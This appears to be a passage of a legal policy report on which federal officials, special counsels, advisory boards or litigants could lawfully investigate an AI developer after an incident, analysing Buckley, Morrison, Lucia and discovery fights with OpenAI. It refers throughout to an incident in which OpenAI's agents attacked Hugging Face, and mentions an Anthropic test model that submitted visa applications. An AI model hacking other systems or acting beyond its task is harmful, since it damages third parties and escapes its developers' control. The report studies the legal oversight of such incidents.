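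*Germaine* concerned a criminal statute, but the Court applied its reasoning to the Appointments Clause in *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), a dispute over customs duty. An importer who disliked the official valuation of goods could ask for a new one by an experienced merchant, who worked with a government appraiser. The customs collector, who was not a department head, chose the merchant. The importers argued that the merchant was an officer whom the collector had no power to appoint. The Court held that the merchant was not an officer because he was an expert chosen for one case, with no general functions and no lasting employment.

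However, if the merchant and the government appraiser agreed, their valuation was final, and customs regulations let appraisers question importers under oath and demand their letters and accounts. These powers make Auffmordt the best precedent for letting a mid-level official pick an expert to investigate a single AI incident. But the Court did not discuss the power to demand evidence when it decided whether the merchant was an officer, and the merchant worked alongside a regular government appraiser.

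The administrative law judges in Lucia had a much more permanent job. They hear the SEC's cases against people it accuses of breaking securities law. They receive career appointments, and statutes set out their duties, pay and how the agency appoints them. The Court found that their position was continuing.

Many investigators would fall in between, in a post that lasts for months or years and then ends. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers, gives three signs that a temporary post counts as continuing: a successor would take over the duties if the holder left, the post is likely to last, and the work is more than incidental to the regular business of government. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York used these signs to decide that special prosecutors appointed by a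 judge held continuing positions.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) adds a historical test to the third factor, based on whether officers have traditionally done the same work largely without interruption. Without this test, Congress could avoid the clause by making the attorney general's post expire every year and then renewing it.

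If the government hired a researcher for six weeks to study the Hugging Face attack, the researcher would be much like the merchant in Auffmordt. An "AI incident investigator" who had a staff and an open-ended term, and who would be replaced after resigning, would be more like the special prosecutors, even if the office closed after one report.

The Appointments Clause refers to offices "established by law." The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause covers someone who uses significant federal power without holding a post that a statute creates or authorizes. As of May 2026, courts were considering that question in lawsuits over Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency.

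### Significant authority

The Supreme Court has never precisely defined significant authority, but it has recognized three kinds: making rules, enforcing the law, and judging disputes. The SEC's judges qualified as officers, even though the commission could review their decisions, because they took testimony, ruled on evidence, enforced orders to produce it, and wrote decisions that included remedies.

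Most government staff lack significant authority, even if their work directly affects the public. The Office of Legal Counsel regards ordinary law enforcement agents and government lawyers as employees because they help a superior who holds the legal power. On that view, FBI agents can search a developer's servers without being officers. FTC staff can likewise draft a demand for OpenAI's records, because a Senate-confirmed commissioner has to sign it.

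### Buckley's line between investigation and enforcement

The most important case for investigators is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created the Federal Election Commission to administer campaign finance law. Congressional leaders chose four of its six voting members and the president chose two, and both the House and the Senate had to confirm all six. This process did not satisfy the Appointments Clause even for the president's two choices, because the clause gives the House no vote on appointments.

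The Supreme Court could have stopped the commission from doing anything at all. Instead, it sorted the commission's powers by type:

| Power | Could the commission keep it without officers? |
|---|---|
| Receiving, publishing and investigating information | Yes |
| Making rules and giving advisory opinions | No |
| Deciding who was eligible for public campaign funds or for federal office | No |
| Suing people to enforce the law | No |

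The Court treated enforcement as the clearest example of a power that requires an officer. A lawsuit is the ultimate remedy when someone breaks the law, and the Constitution makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Congress therefore cannot give the power to bring such lawsuits to people it has chosen itself. Rulemaking and eligibility decisions also required officers because they were significant duties under a public law.

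Investigation was different because Congress could have assigned the same work to one of its own committees. The Court said that people who are not officers may help with tasks that Congress can perform itself, or do work that is sufficiently removed from administering and enforcing the law.

### The argument that fact-finders need not be officers

On a straightforward reading of Buckley, a federal body that only investigates and reports needs no officers. It could obtain OpenAI's logs, question its staff and publish an account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, as long as someone else decided whether to punish the company or change the rules.

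*Buckley* also gives some support for letting such a body compel evidence. When the Court approved the commission's investigative powers, it quoted its explanation in *McGrain v. Daugherty* of why Congress needs to compel evidence. The election statute let the commission subpoena witnesses and demand records. Under the program that publicly funded presidential primary candidates, anyone who knowingly and willfully refused the commission's request for records risked up to five years in prison. The Court did not distinguish these powers from the investigative work that the commission could continue.

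The idea is older than Buckley. In the 1890s the House Judiciary Committee concluded that members of Congress could also sit on commissions that Congress had created to "investigate and report," because such commissioners held no federal office. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on the committee's report in 2007, and in 2025 it read Buckley to mean that the election commission's investigative powers were not significant authority. The 9/11 Commission is consistent with this view, since it had subpoena power and congressional leaders chose most of its members.

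### Subpoenas and the comparison with Congress

The main objection is that a subpoena coerces private people. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2007 opinion describes an officer's power as the lawful ability to bind the government or third parties for the public benefit. An investigator who orders OpenAI to produce its logs seems to exercise that power. The House committee of the 1890s was also describing commissioners who could not "do any act affecting the rights of a single individual citizen."

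Other cases also suggest that the power to compel evidence helps make someone an officer. In *Ex parte Pool* (1821), Virginia judges disagreed about a federal law that let state justices of the peace jail deserting sailors until trial. A dissenting judge thought the justices were federal officers partly because they could compel witnesses to attend. The majority did not dispute that such powers mattered, but thought the work too occasional to create an office. In *Lucia*, the power to take testimony and enforce demands for evidence helped make the SEC's judges officers, though they used it to decide cases rather than to investigate.

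In 2020 the Supreme Court held that members of a financial oversight board for Puerto Rico were not officers of the United States, even though the board could hold hearings and issue subpoenas. The Court reached this conclusion partly because Puerto Rican law, rather than federal law, backed those powers. This reasoning suggests that investigative powers backed by federal law can count toward officer status. But the Court was deciding whether the board's duties were mainly local, so the case does not settle how much a federal subpoena matters.

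A defender of Buckley can answer that a subpoena has limited force because an agency needs a judge to enforce it. This answer helps, but it means the body would have to sue a private company. Buckley reserved for officers the main responsibility for civil lawsuits that vindicate public rights, and it is unclear whether that includes a suit merely to obtain documents. Congress could reduce the risk by having the Justice Department bring those suits.

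A temporary commission that reports to Congress is plausibly doing the work of a congressional committee. That comparison is weaker for an investigator inside the Commerce Department whose findings go to officials deciding whether to penalize a developer. Buckley allows people who are not officers to do work far enough removed from enforcement, but collecting evidence for a penalty is fairly close to enforcement. However, the Congressional Research Service reads later decisions and opinions as suggesting that purely investigative work may not be significant authority, even when it relates to enforcement.

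Buckley therefore strongly supports a commission that investigates an AI incident and reports to Congress, but it offers much weaker support for a permanent executive investigator who issues subpoenas in their own name and passes the results to enforcers. The Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether federal subpoena power alone makes someone an officer.

The test could also change. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would treat every federal civil official responsible for an ongoing statutory duty as an officer. A permanent fact-finder would probably qualify under that rule, even without subpoena power. The Office of Legal Counsel has declined to adopt the rule, partly because it could change how the government hires much of its workforce.

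### Principal and inferior officers

Both kinds of officer exercise significant authority, so the importance of the job does not separate them. The main difference is supervision.

The Supreme Court took a broader approach in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which concerned a statute that let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate and prosecute senior officials. The Court held that the counsel was an inferior officer, partly because the job was limited to a single task and the office ended when that task was complete. This reasoning would help the government defend a department head's appointment of an investigator for one AI incident.

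*Edmond v. United States* (1997), a case about military appeals judges, focused on supervision. The Court described inferior officers as people whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by officers whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. A senior military lawyer could remove the judges from their assignments without giving a reason, and a higher court within the executive branch could review their decisions. The judges therefore could not issue a final decision for the government unless other executive officers allowed it.

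In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court found that administrative patent judges had too much power for inferior officers because nobody in the executive branch could review some of their decisions. The Court fixed this by letting the director of the patent office review those decisions, and said the director did not have to review every one.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) is especially relevant to AI because it concerned a panel of experts, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends health measures such as screening tests. The panel was purely advisory until a 2010 law required private insurers to cover certain services it recommended. Its members then became officers, although they still made recommendations. The Court held that they were inferior officers because the secretary of health and human services could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations.

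The same thing could happen to an AI panel. Its members could remain advisers if they only suggested that developers isolate their tests better, but they would probably become officers if Congress later required developers to follow their suggestions.

The Court also said in Braidwood that a supervisor does not need the power to make an inferior officer act against a private party, such as by opening an investigation. A commerce secretary could therefore let an AI investigator choose which incidents to examine. But the secretary might still need the power to block the investigator's binding decisions or dismiss the investigator, which would limit the office's independence.

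### Who may appoint an officer

A principal officer always needs the Senate's consent, and so does an inferior officer unless Congress has passed a law allowing a simpler appointment. That law does not have to use the word "appoint." In Braidwood, the Court found this authority in two statutes read together, one telling an agency director to "convene" the task force and another transferring the director's powers to the secretary.

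For this purpose, a department head can be a cabinet secretary or the leadership of a freestanding agency, including a commission such as the SEC. The commerce secretary qualifies, but the director of the department's AI testing center almost certainly does not. The secretary cannot let the director make the final choice, although the center's staff could interview candidates and recommend one.

Congress can require relevant qualifications, such as experience in testing frontier models, but it cannot choose the person. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected a review board for Washington's airports whose nine members were all members of Congress. The airports' directors had to choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The Court has upheld a law that required the president to consider a list of six judges for places on a sentencing commission. Requiring the president to consider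 METR's suggestions for an AI board would be easier to defend than requiring the president to choose from them, though the courts have not settled how large a role private groups may play.

### Five imagined AI investigators

The table applies the test to five people who might investigate an AI developer for the federal government.

| Investigator | Officer? | Is the answer settled? |
|---|---|---|
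| A paid expert who advises an agency | No | Yes, if the advice binds nobody |
| A contractor who examines logs | No | Yes, for an ordinary contract |
| An investigator of one incident, with subpoena power | Perhaps | No |
| A member of a standing board | Yes, if the board enforces the law or makes rules; perhaps, if it only finds facts | Only for boards with enforcement or rulemaking power |
| A prosecutor who decides whether to bring charges | Yes | Yes |

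A researcher paid by the Commerce Department to explain what OpenAI's transcripts show would not need to be appointed as an officer. The researcher has no legal power over OpenAI or the department, and officials can ignore the advice. This holds even if the officials lack the expertise to disagree with it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that presidential advisers can have great practical influence over agencies without becoming officers, provided they receive no legal power.

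A security company hired to search logs the government has already obtained provides a service, much like the coal supplier in the Court's example. But a contract does not automatically exempt the company from the Appointments Clause. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that Congress could not avoid the clause by hiring a contractor to run the Justice Department. If a long-term contract let the security company decide when OpenAI could restart its tests, the company would be exercising government power. Depending on the arrangement, a court might then apply the clause or the separate limits on giving such power to private parties.

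The single-incident investigator is the hardest of the five to classify. Congress might let the director of the federal testing center choose a researcher to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and give the researcher power to subpoena logs and question staff. The government would argue that the researcher is not an officer, citing Auffmordt because the researcher is an expert chosen for one case, and Buckley because the researcher can only report. OpenAI would point out that the independent counsel in Morrison also had a temporary job and was still an officer. The government might reply that the counsel could prosecute people and the researcher cannot.

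The researcher would be more likely to fall outside the Appointments Clause if the appointment were short and personal and ended with the report. A large staff and a term of several years would make it harder for the government to argue that the researcher is not an officer. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by having the commerce secretary appoint and supervise the researcher, who would then be an inferior officer at most. The secretary can appoint inferior officers if a law authorizes it.

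Members of a standing board clearly hold continuing positions, because each seat passes to someone else when a term ends. If the board could fine a developer or write safety rules, its members would be officers, and they would be principal officers if only the president supervised them. If the board could only investigate and publish, Buckley suggests that its members need not be officers, but a court could disagree because the board would have subpoena power and sit in the executive branch. Having the president nominate the members and the Senate confirm them would satisfy the clause either way. Congress would run the greatest risk by letting its own leaders choose some members.

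A prosecutor who can decide whether to charge a developer is an officer. In Morrison, the Court thought this was clear even for an independent counsel whose job was temporary. The executive branch considers lawyers who only assist the prosecutor to be employees, but Justices Thomas and Gorsuch probably would not. It is less certain whether a prosecutor can be an inferior officer without close supervision by the attorney general. Morrison supports that result, but the Court's later emphasis on supervision makes it harder to defend.

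## Can the president or a department name an outside investigator without a new law?

The president and department heads can name an outside investigator without a new law, but the investigator's powers have to come from an existing statute. The president can use an executive order to organize officials who already hold legal powers or to gather advice for them, but not to create an office with new power to subpoena a developer such as OpenAI.

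President Trump has claimed somewhat more authority. In early 2025 he fired the board of the Inter-American Foundation, a small agency that supports community projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, and named a State Department official, Peter Marocco, as an acting board member. No statute clearly allowed this, so the government relied partly on the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out. *Can the President Appoint Principal Officers Without the Senate?* (O'Connell, 2025) found that no court had accepted this argument. A federal judge in Washington rejected it in April 2025 and voided Marocco's decisions for the foundation.

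O'Connell concedes that a president might be able to name a temporary official in a true emergency, such as the sudden death of the defense secretary in wartime. An uncontrolled AI agent in the power grid might come close to that. The Hugging Face attack, however, had ended before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### The statutes behind special counsels

The best-tested way to bring in an outsider is to appoint a special counsel, a lawyer whom the attorney general picks to run a sensitive criminal investigation. Congress let the independent counsel law at issue in *Morrison v. Olson* expire in 1999. The Justice Department has since relied on its own regulations and four older provisions in Title 28 of the U.S. Code.

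| Section | What it does |
|---|---|
| 509 | Gives the attorney general almost all the functions of the department's other officers |
| 510 | Lets the attorney general authorize others in the department to perform those functions |
| 515 | Lets an attorney "specially appointed" by the attorney general conduct legal proceedings, including before a grand jury, and provides for commissioning such lawyers as special assistants or special attorneys |
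| 533 | Lets the attorney general appoint officials to detect and prosecute crimes |

None of the four mentions a special counsel. The dispute is over whether they add up to a power to appoint one.

The Supreme Court touched on this question in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). Leon Jaworski, the Watergate special prosecutor, had subpoenaed President Nixon's tape recordings for a criminal trial. Nixon's lawyers argued that a court could not settle a dispute between the president and a subordinate. The Court unanimously rejected that argument because the attorney general had issued a regulation that let Jaworski contest the president's claims of privilege, and the regulation bound the executive branch as long as it remained in force. The Court also wrote that Congress had given the attorney general power to appoint subordinate officers, and it cited the four provisions. But nobody in the case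 had challenged Jaworski's appointment, so lawyers still disagree about whether that passage binds other courts or is only dictum.

### The Mueller rulings

In 2017, the acting attorney general appointed Robert Mueller, a former FBI director, as special counsel to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election. Concord Management and Consulting, a Russian company Mueller had charged, asked for its indictment to be dismissed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* denied the request, holding that Mueller was an inferior officer and that Congress had by law allowed the acting attorney general to appoint him.

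Andrew Miller, a witness who refused to comply with Mueller's grand jury subpoenas, challenged Mueller's appointment in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) after a judge had held him in contempt. Miller argued that Mueller was a principal officer and therefore needed the Senate's consent, according to Justia's *In re* (2019). The court disagreed because the attorney general could revoke the special counsel regulations at any time, so Mueller remained under supervision even though the regulations gave him some independence. It also treated the passage in Nixon as binding, because the Supreme Court had to find that Jaworski had valid authority before it could hear his case.

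Miller also objected to who had made the appointment. Attorney General Jeff Sessions had recused himself from the investigation, so his deputy, Rod Rosenstein, had chosen Mueller. Constitutional Accountability Center's *In Re* (2019) notes that the court unanimously counted Rosenstein as the head of the department because he was acting attorney general for that matter.

In 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel considered it unsettled whether a department head could delegate the power to appoint inferior officers. In October 2025 the Justice Department told an appeals court that a department head cannot, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOJ Argues That Agency Head Cannot Delegate Power To Appoint Inferior Officers*. Under that view, an acting attorney general could still choose a special counsel, but a deputy who had only been delegated some of the attorney general's powers could not.

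### The Smith ruling

In 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland appointed Jack Smith, a former prosecutor, to investigate Donald Trump. Smith charged Trump with illegally keeping classified documents at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home. In July 2024 Aileen Cannon, a federal trial judge in Florida, dismissed the case because she found Smith's appointment unlawful.

Judge Cannon read sections 509 and 510 as only moving existing functions around within the department. She read section 515 as describing lawyers whom the attorney general has appointed under some other law, and section 533 as covering officials such as FBI agents, so she concluded that neither authorizes a prosecutor with roughly the powers of a U.S. attorney. She regarded the passage in Nixon as dictum. She also found that Smith's office had no right to the fund that paid for it. Two weeks earlier, Justice Thomas had raised similar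 doubts about the statutes in an opinion that no other justice joined.

The Justice Department appealed, but it dropped the case against Trump after he won the 2024 election and the case against his two co-defendants after he took office. No appeals court ever reviewed Cannon's reasoning on the merits. Two later disputes might seem to offer another chance:

- In February 2026 Cannon permanently blocked the release of the Mar-a-Lago volume of Smith's report, on the ground that her earlier ruling had invalidated all his acts. Law & Crime's *Trump, DOJ spend 130 pages supporting Judge Cannon's 'discretion'* describes the appeals. They mainly concern whether two outside groups could intervene to seek the report, so the judges may never reach the appointment. Litman (2026), in *Putting Jack Smith’s Report Back Under Wraps*, reports that the appeals court took the case off its November calendar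 without setting a new date.
- In September 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn sued Smith over another investigation and asked a federal court in Tennessee to declare his appointment unlawful. Smith asked the court to dismiss the suit in November, as Naham (2026) recounts in *'Validly appointed' Jack Smith slams Cannon's 'outlier ruling'*. He argues that he is immune from damages even if the appointment was invalid, which gives the judge a way to avoid part of the question.

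Existing precedent mostly supports special counsel appointments. Cannon has a fair point that no statute plainly creates the job, but a trial judge can reach her conclusion only by setting aside a passage the Supreme Court wrote about the same provisions. Lower courts usually follow such passages even when they could call them dicta. The Supreme Court would be freer to agree with her.

### A special counsel for an AI incident

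Attorney General Todd Blanche could appoint a special counsel for the Hugging Face attack without a new law. The department's regulations call for one when a criminal investigation is warranted, the department has a conflict of interest or faces other extraordinary circumstances, and an outside appointment would serve the public interest. Some might see a conflict in the government's close dealings with OpenAI over AI policy. But the decision is his, and nobody can force him to make the appointment.

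The regulations also require the special counsel to be a lawyer, so a specialist in testing models could only work on the special counsel's staff. The special counsel could use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants to get material that METR could not, including the records of the July 19 compromise of OpenAI's own systems. A warrant might also cover the encrypted research model.

But the investigation would have to concern a possible crime, and it is far from clear that the attack involved one. At the end, the special counsel would give the attorney general a confidential report on the decisions to prosecute or not. The attorney general could keep the report secret, so the investigation would be a poor way to tell other developers what had gone wrong.

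OpenAI could challenge the appointment by asking a judge to cancel a subpoena. Neither the D.C. Circuit's ruling nor Cannon's binds a judge in San Francisco, where the company is based, though the judge would have to address the Nixon decision. Blanche could avoid most of the risk by appointing a Senate-confirmed U.S. attorney, but that person would be an insider. An acting U.S. attorney would be a riskier choice. CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* reports that the department lost one such case in 2026 after arguing that the title of "special attorney" gave the prosecutor subpoena power.

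### Temporary advisers and the Musk lawsuits

A department that wants an AI researcher for a few months can hire one as a special government employee, a person who works for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. The status mainly determines which ethics rules apply. It carries no power over private companies, and the department still needs a statute that lets it hire the person. David Sacks, President Trump's first AI czar, held this status and left the post when his term ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

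The most important recent dispute about such advisers concerns Elon Musk, who in early 2025 was a special government employee with the title of senior adviser to the president. He was also widely seen as the leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House effort to cut spending and staff. Current and former employees of the foreign aid agency USAID sued in Maryland, and a group of states led by New Mexico sued in Washington, D.C. Both groups claimed that Musk was making decisions that only a properly appointed officer could make. The government replied that he advised the president and had no formal authority to make decisions.

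In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang ruled in the Maryland case that Musk had likely violated the Appointments Clause, because the evidence suggested that Musk had decided to close USAID's headquarters without approval from any official with the authority to close it. Ten days later an appeals court put the order on hold. It thought the government would probably show that authorized officials had approved the main decisions, and that even great influence over them did not make Musk an officer.

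In May 2025 Judge Tanya Chutkan let the states' lawsuit go ahead. The government had argued that the clause could not apply to Musk because he held no office that Congress had created. Chutkan thought that reading would let a president escape the clause by handing out power informally. Neither case had produced a final ruling on the question by May 2026.

The judges disagreed more about what Musk had done than about what an adviser may do. An FTC adviser could still recommend a demand for OpenAI's records. But if the adviser ordered OpenAI on their own authority to hand over its logs or stop a test, the company could refuse, and it would have a good Appointments Clause argument if the government tried to enforce the order. The hardest case is an official who signs whatever the adviser drafts, though under the appeals court's approach the signature would probably be enough.

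Contractors can do similar support work, but federal contracting rules have long barred them from conducting criminal investigations, and Congress has sometimes restricted them further. In 2014 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel for more than $2 million to help it audit Microsoft, under a regulation that let outside lawyers question witnesses whom the IRS had summoned. A federal judge enforced the summonses over Microsoft's objection but wrote that the firm's level of involvement troubled him. In 2019 Congress changed the law so that only IRS employees and the agency's own lawyers may question such witnesses under oath. Outside experts can still analyze the records, and a department investigating an AI developer could divide the work the same way.

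### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Advisers can also serve together as a board. In 2021 President Biden issued an executive order directing the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major hacks and recommended ways to prevent more. Its members were federal officials and experts from private companies. The order needed no new law because a 2002 statute already let the secretary of homeland security create advisory committees.

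The board had no subpoena power. It depended on companies to answer its questions, much as METR did, though a company might find it harder to refuse a government board.

The board's 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft shows what cooperation can achieve. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen digital signing key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft cooperated, and the board still concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. But the board could not find out how the hackers had obtained the key, and a subpoena would not have helped, because Microsoft did not know either.

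In 2023 the department asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, which was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. No law protected the members' seats or required anyone to finish the investigation.

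### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced an interagency task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he had told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, defense official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

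The task force adopted its charter on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period would end around February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability."

The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Michael is to build a system for developers to report hacks and other problems to the government. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at that first meeting.

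Nothing published about the task force gives it power to compel anyone, and its members could not give it that power by adopting a charter. Ferguson's FTC can demand records, and The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that Kupor wants to work through the FTC, the Justice Department and the SEC under existing law. Each agency would still have to follow its own procedures and stay within its own subject area. If Clayton wrote to OpenAI for the July 19 records, the company could decline, though it might be unwise to refuse a friend of the FTC chairman.

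The Justice Department has set up a separate task force to coordinate its own AI cases. The task force, which includes the FBI, asks prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. They can skip the notice if they risk losing evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. None of this gives prosecutors new powers. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the notices could slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to lobby.

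### The White House accord

The developers' promises come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The controls are meant partly to stop models from hacking other systems.

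The accord set no dates, but *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some on December 3 after meeting the task force. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

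President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it seems to have no legal force, and no agency can fine a company for missing a deadline. The FTC might bring a deception case against a developer that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned, but probably not against one that openly abandoned the accord.

The auditor could be useful after an incident because the developer might already have given it access to logs and staff. But the developer will choose the auditor, and the published commitments do not require the auditor to investigate incidents or publish its findings. The government has not reserved a right to see the audit.

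### Federal advisory committee law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally covers groups that the government sets up or uses to get collective advice for the president or federal agencies, if at least one member is not a regular federal official. A covered committee must file a charter before it meets, and its members must represent a fair balance of views. A federal official has to attend every meeting. The committee normally has to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its papers, though it can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information. The committee expires after two years unless the government renews it.

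The act gives a committee no power to demand evidence. It limits committees to advice unless a statute or the president directs otherwise, but the president cannot give them subpoena power that Congress has not granted.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had private members, but its founding statute let the secretary exempt it from the act, so it could review sensitive evidence in private. The Super Intelligence Force probably falls outside the act because all its named leaders are full-time officials. The president's council of science advisers has private members, including Sacks as co-chair, and has traditionally operated under the act, so its report on AI risks may leave more of a public record than the task force's work.

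If the task force added outside researchers as full members to investigate an incident, the act would probably apply. The task force could avoid this by consulting each researcher separately, because the act covers advice from a group. As director of national intelligence, Clayton also has the unusual power to exempt an advisory committee in his own office from the act if he determines that it cannot comply for national security reasons. An exempt panel on the Hugging Face attack could meet entirely in secret, but it would still need OpenAI's permission to see the logs.

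## What can courts and private litigants make a developer reveal?

People who sue an AI developer can get its internal records through discovery, the stage before a civil trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence that the other requests. A judge can punish a side that refuses.

### Who can sue and what they can demand

A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury that the developer probably caused. A researcher who only wants to know why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 has no case. Hugging Face could probably sue, and the people whose login credentials the agents used might be able to if they lost something as a result. The federal hacking law lets victims sue, but they would have the same trouble proving intent as a prosecutor would. A negligence claim would avoid that problem because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. If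 victims settle privately, the public may learn nothing.

The plaintiff must first file a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible, and many judges pause discovery while they decide whether to dismiss the case. The reports that METR and OpenAI published on the attack would help a plaintiff write such a complaint, since no outsider could have found most of the facts in them alone.

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set out what each side can demand from the other. Rule 26 allows discovery of anything relevant to a claim or defense, unless it is privileged or the burden of producing it is out of proportion to the needs of the case. Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's documents, data and physical objects. The power to test could matter a great deal after an AI incident, because the FTC has no clear power to run experiments on a company's model.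 A plaintiff could ask a judge to let an expert rerun the research model behind the attack. OpenAI would surely object that the model is dangerous and secret, and it is hard to predict how a judge would rule.

Rule 45 lets litigants subpoena people and organizations outside the lawsuit, so Hugging Face could subpoena METR's notes or CrowdStrike's records. A judge may cancel a subpoena that seeks trade secrets or the opinions of an expert whom neither side hired. METR could use the protection for expert opinions to withhold its unpublished analysis, but probably not its record of what it saw.

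A company must start preserving evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses data that nobody can replace, Rule 37 lets the judge order steps to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the lost data was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to keep it from its opponent. A developer probably faces neither consequence if its routine 30-day deletion erases the logs before anyone has reason to expect a lawsuit.

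A litigant who obtains evidence may still be barred from publishing it, because judges often issue protective orders that limit who may read sensitive evidence and how they may use it. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), a religious group sued a newspaper for defamation, and the newspaper demanded the names of the group's donors. The Supreme Court held that a judge could bar the newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through discovery. Hugging Face might likewise learn why the agents attacked it but not be allowed to tell the public. People outside the case have a better chance of seeing evidence that a party attaches to an important motion, because court filings are generally open unless a judge seals them.

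### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The best example of discovery against a frontier developer comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other news organizations later joined in. The plaintiffs wanted the training data to show what OpenAI had copied, and ChatGPT's output logs to show how often the chatbot repeated or replaced their work.

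In January 2025 the news organizations asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, to make OpenAI stop deleting logs. She refused to make the company keep all of them, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would. In her *Order* (2025), dated May 13, Wang told the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26.

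*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that the two sides negotiated a deal ending OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of September 26. Judge Wang approved the deal on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already saved, but not chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The parties also fought over how many logs the news organizations could read. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The news organizations later asked for 120 million of the tens of billions that OpenAI had preserved, and accepted its offer of a 20 million-conversation sample (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the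 conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

Wang rejected the proposal in November, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had argued that the demand was disproportionate under Rule 26 and invaded the privacy of uninvolved users. The judges accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought the small sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave enough protection. They also considered the other conversations relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers even when it does not copy them. OpenAI complied, and in March Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

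The news organizations say they still did not get honest answers. In a motion for sanctions dated July 9, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order, and of replacing millions of the logs the plaintiffs had chosen for the sample. They also say OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data. The court therefore had the plaintiffs' lawyers search the data themselves, on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. Wang later found an OpenAI witness poorly prepared, so he testified again in April 2026, after fact discovery had closed. The plaintiffs say he then admitted that OpenAI had been able to run such searches all along.

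OpenAI denies misrepresenting its abilities or breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Much of the testimony in the motion is redacted, so outsiders cannot judge who is right, and no ruling on the motion appears to be public. In early November, the parties were still waiting for Stein to decide whether the training was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

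These plaintiffs gained deeper access to OpenAI than METR did. They inspected training data, which METR has so far only proposed doing after an incident, and questioned a company witness under oath. But almost two years passed between their first requests, in February 2024, and Stein's ruling on the sample. METR got most of its missing transcripts within weeks because OpenAI chose to supply them.

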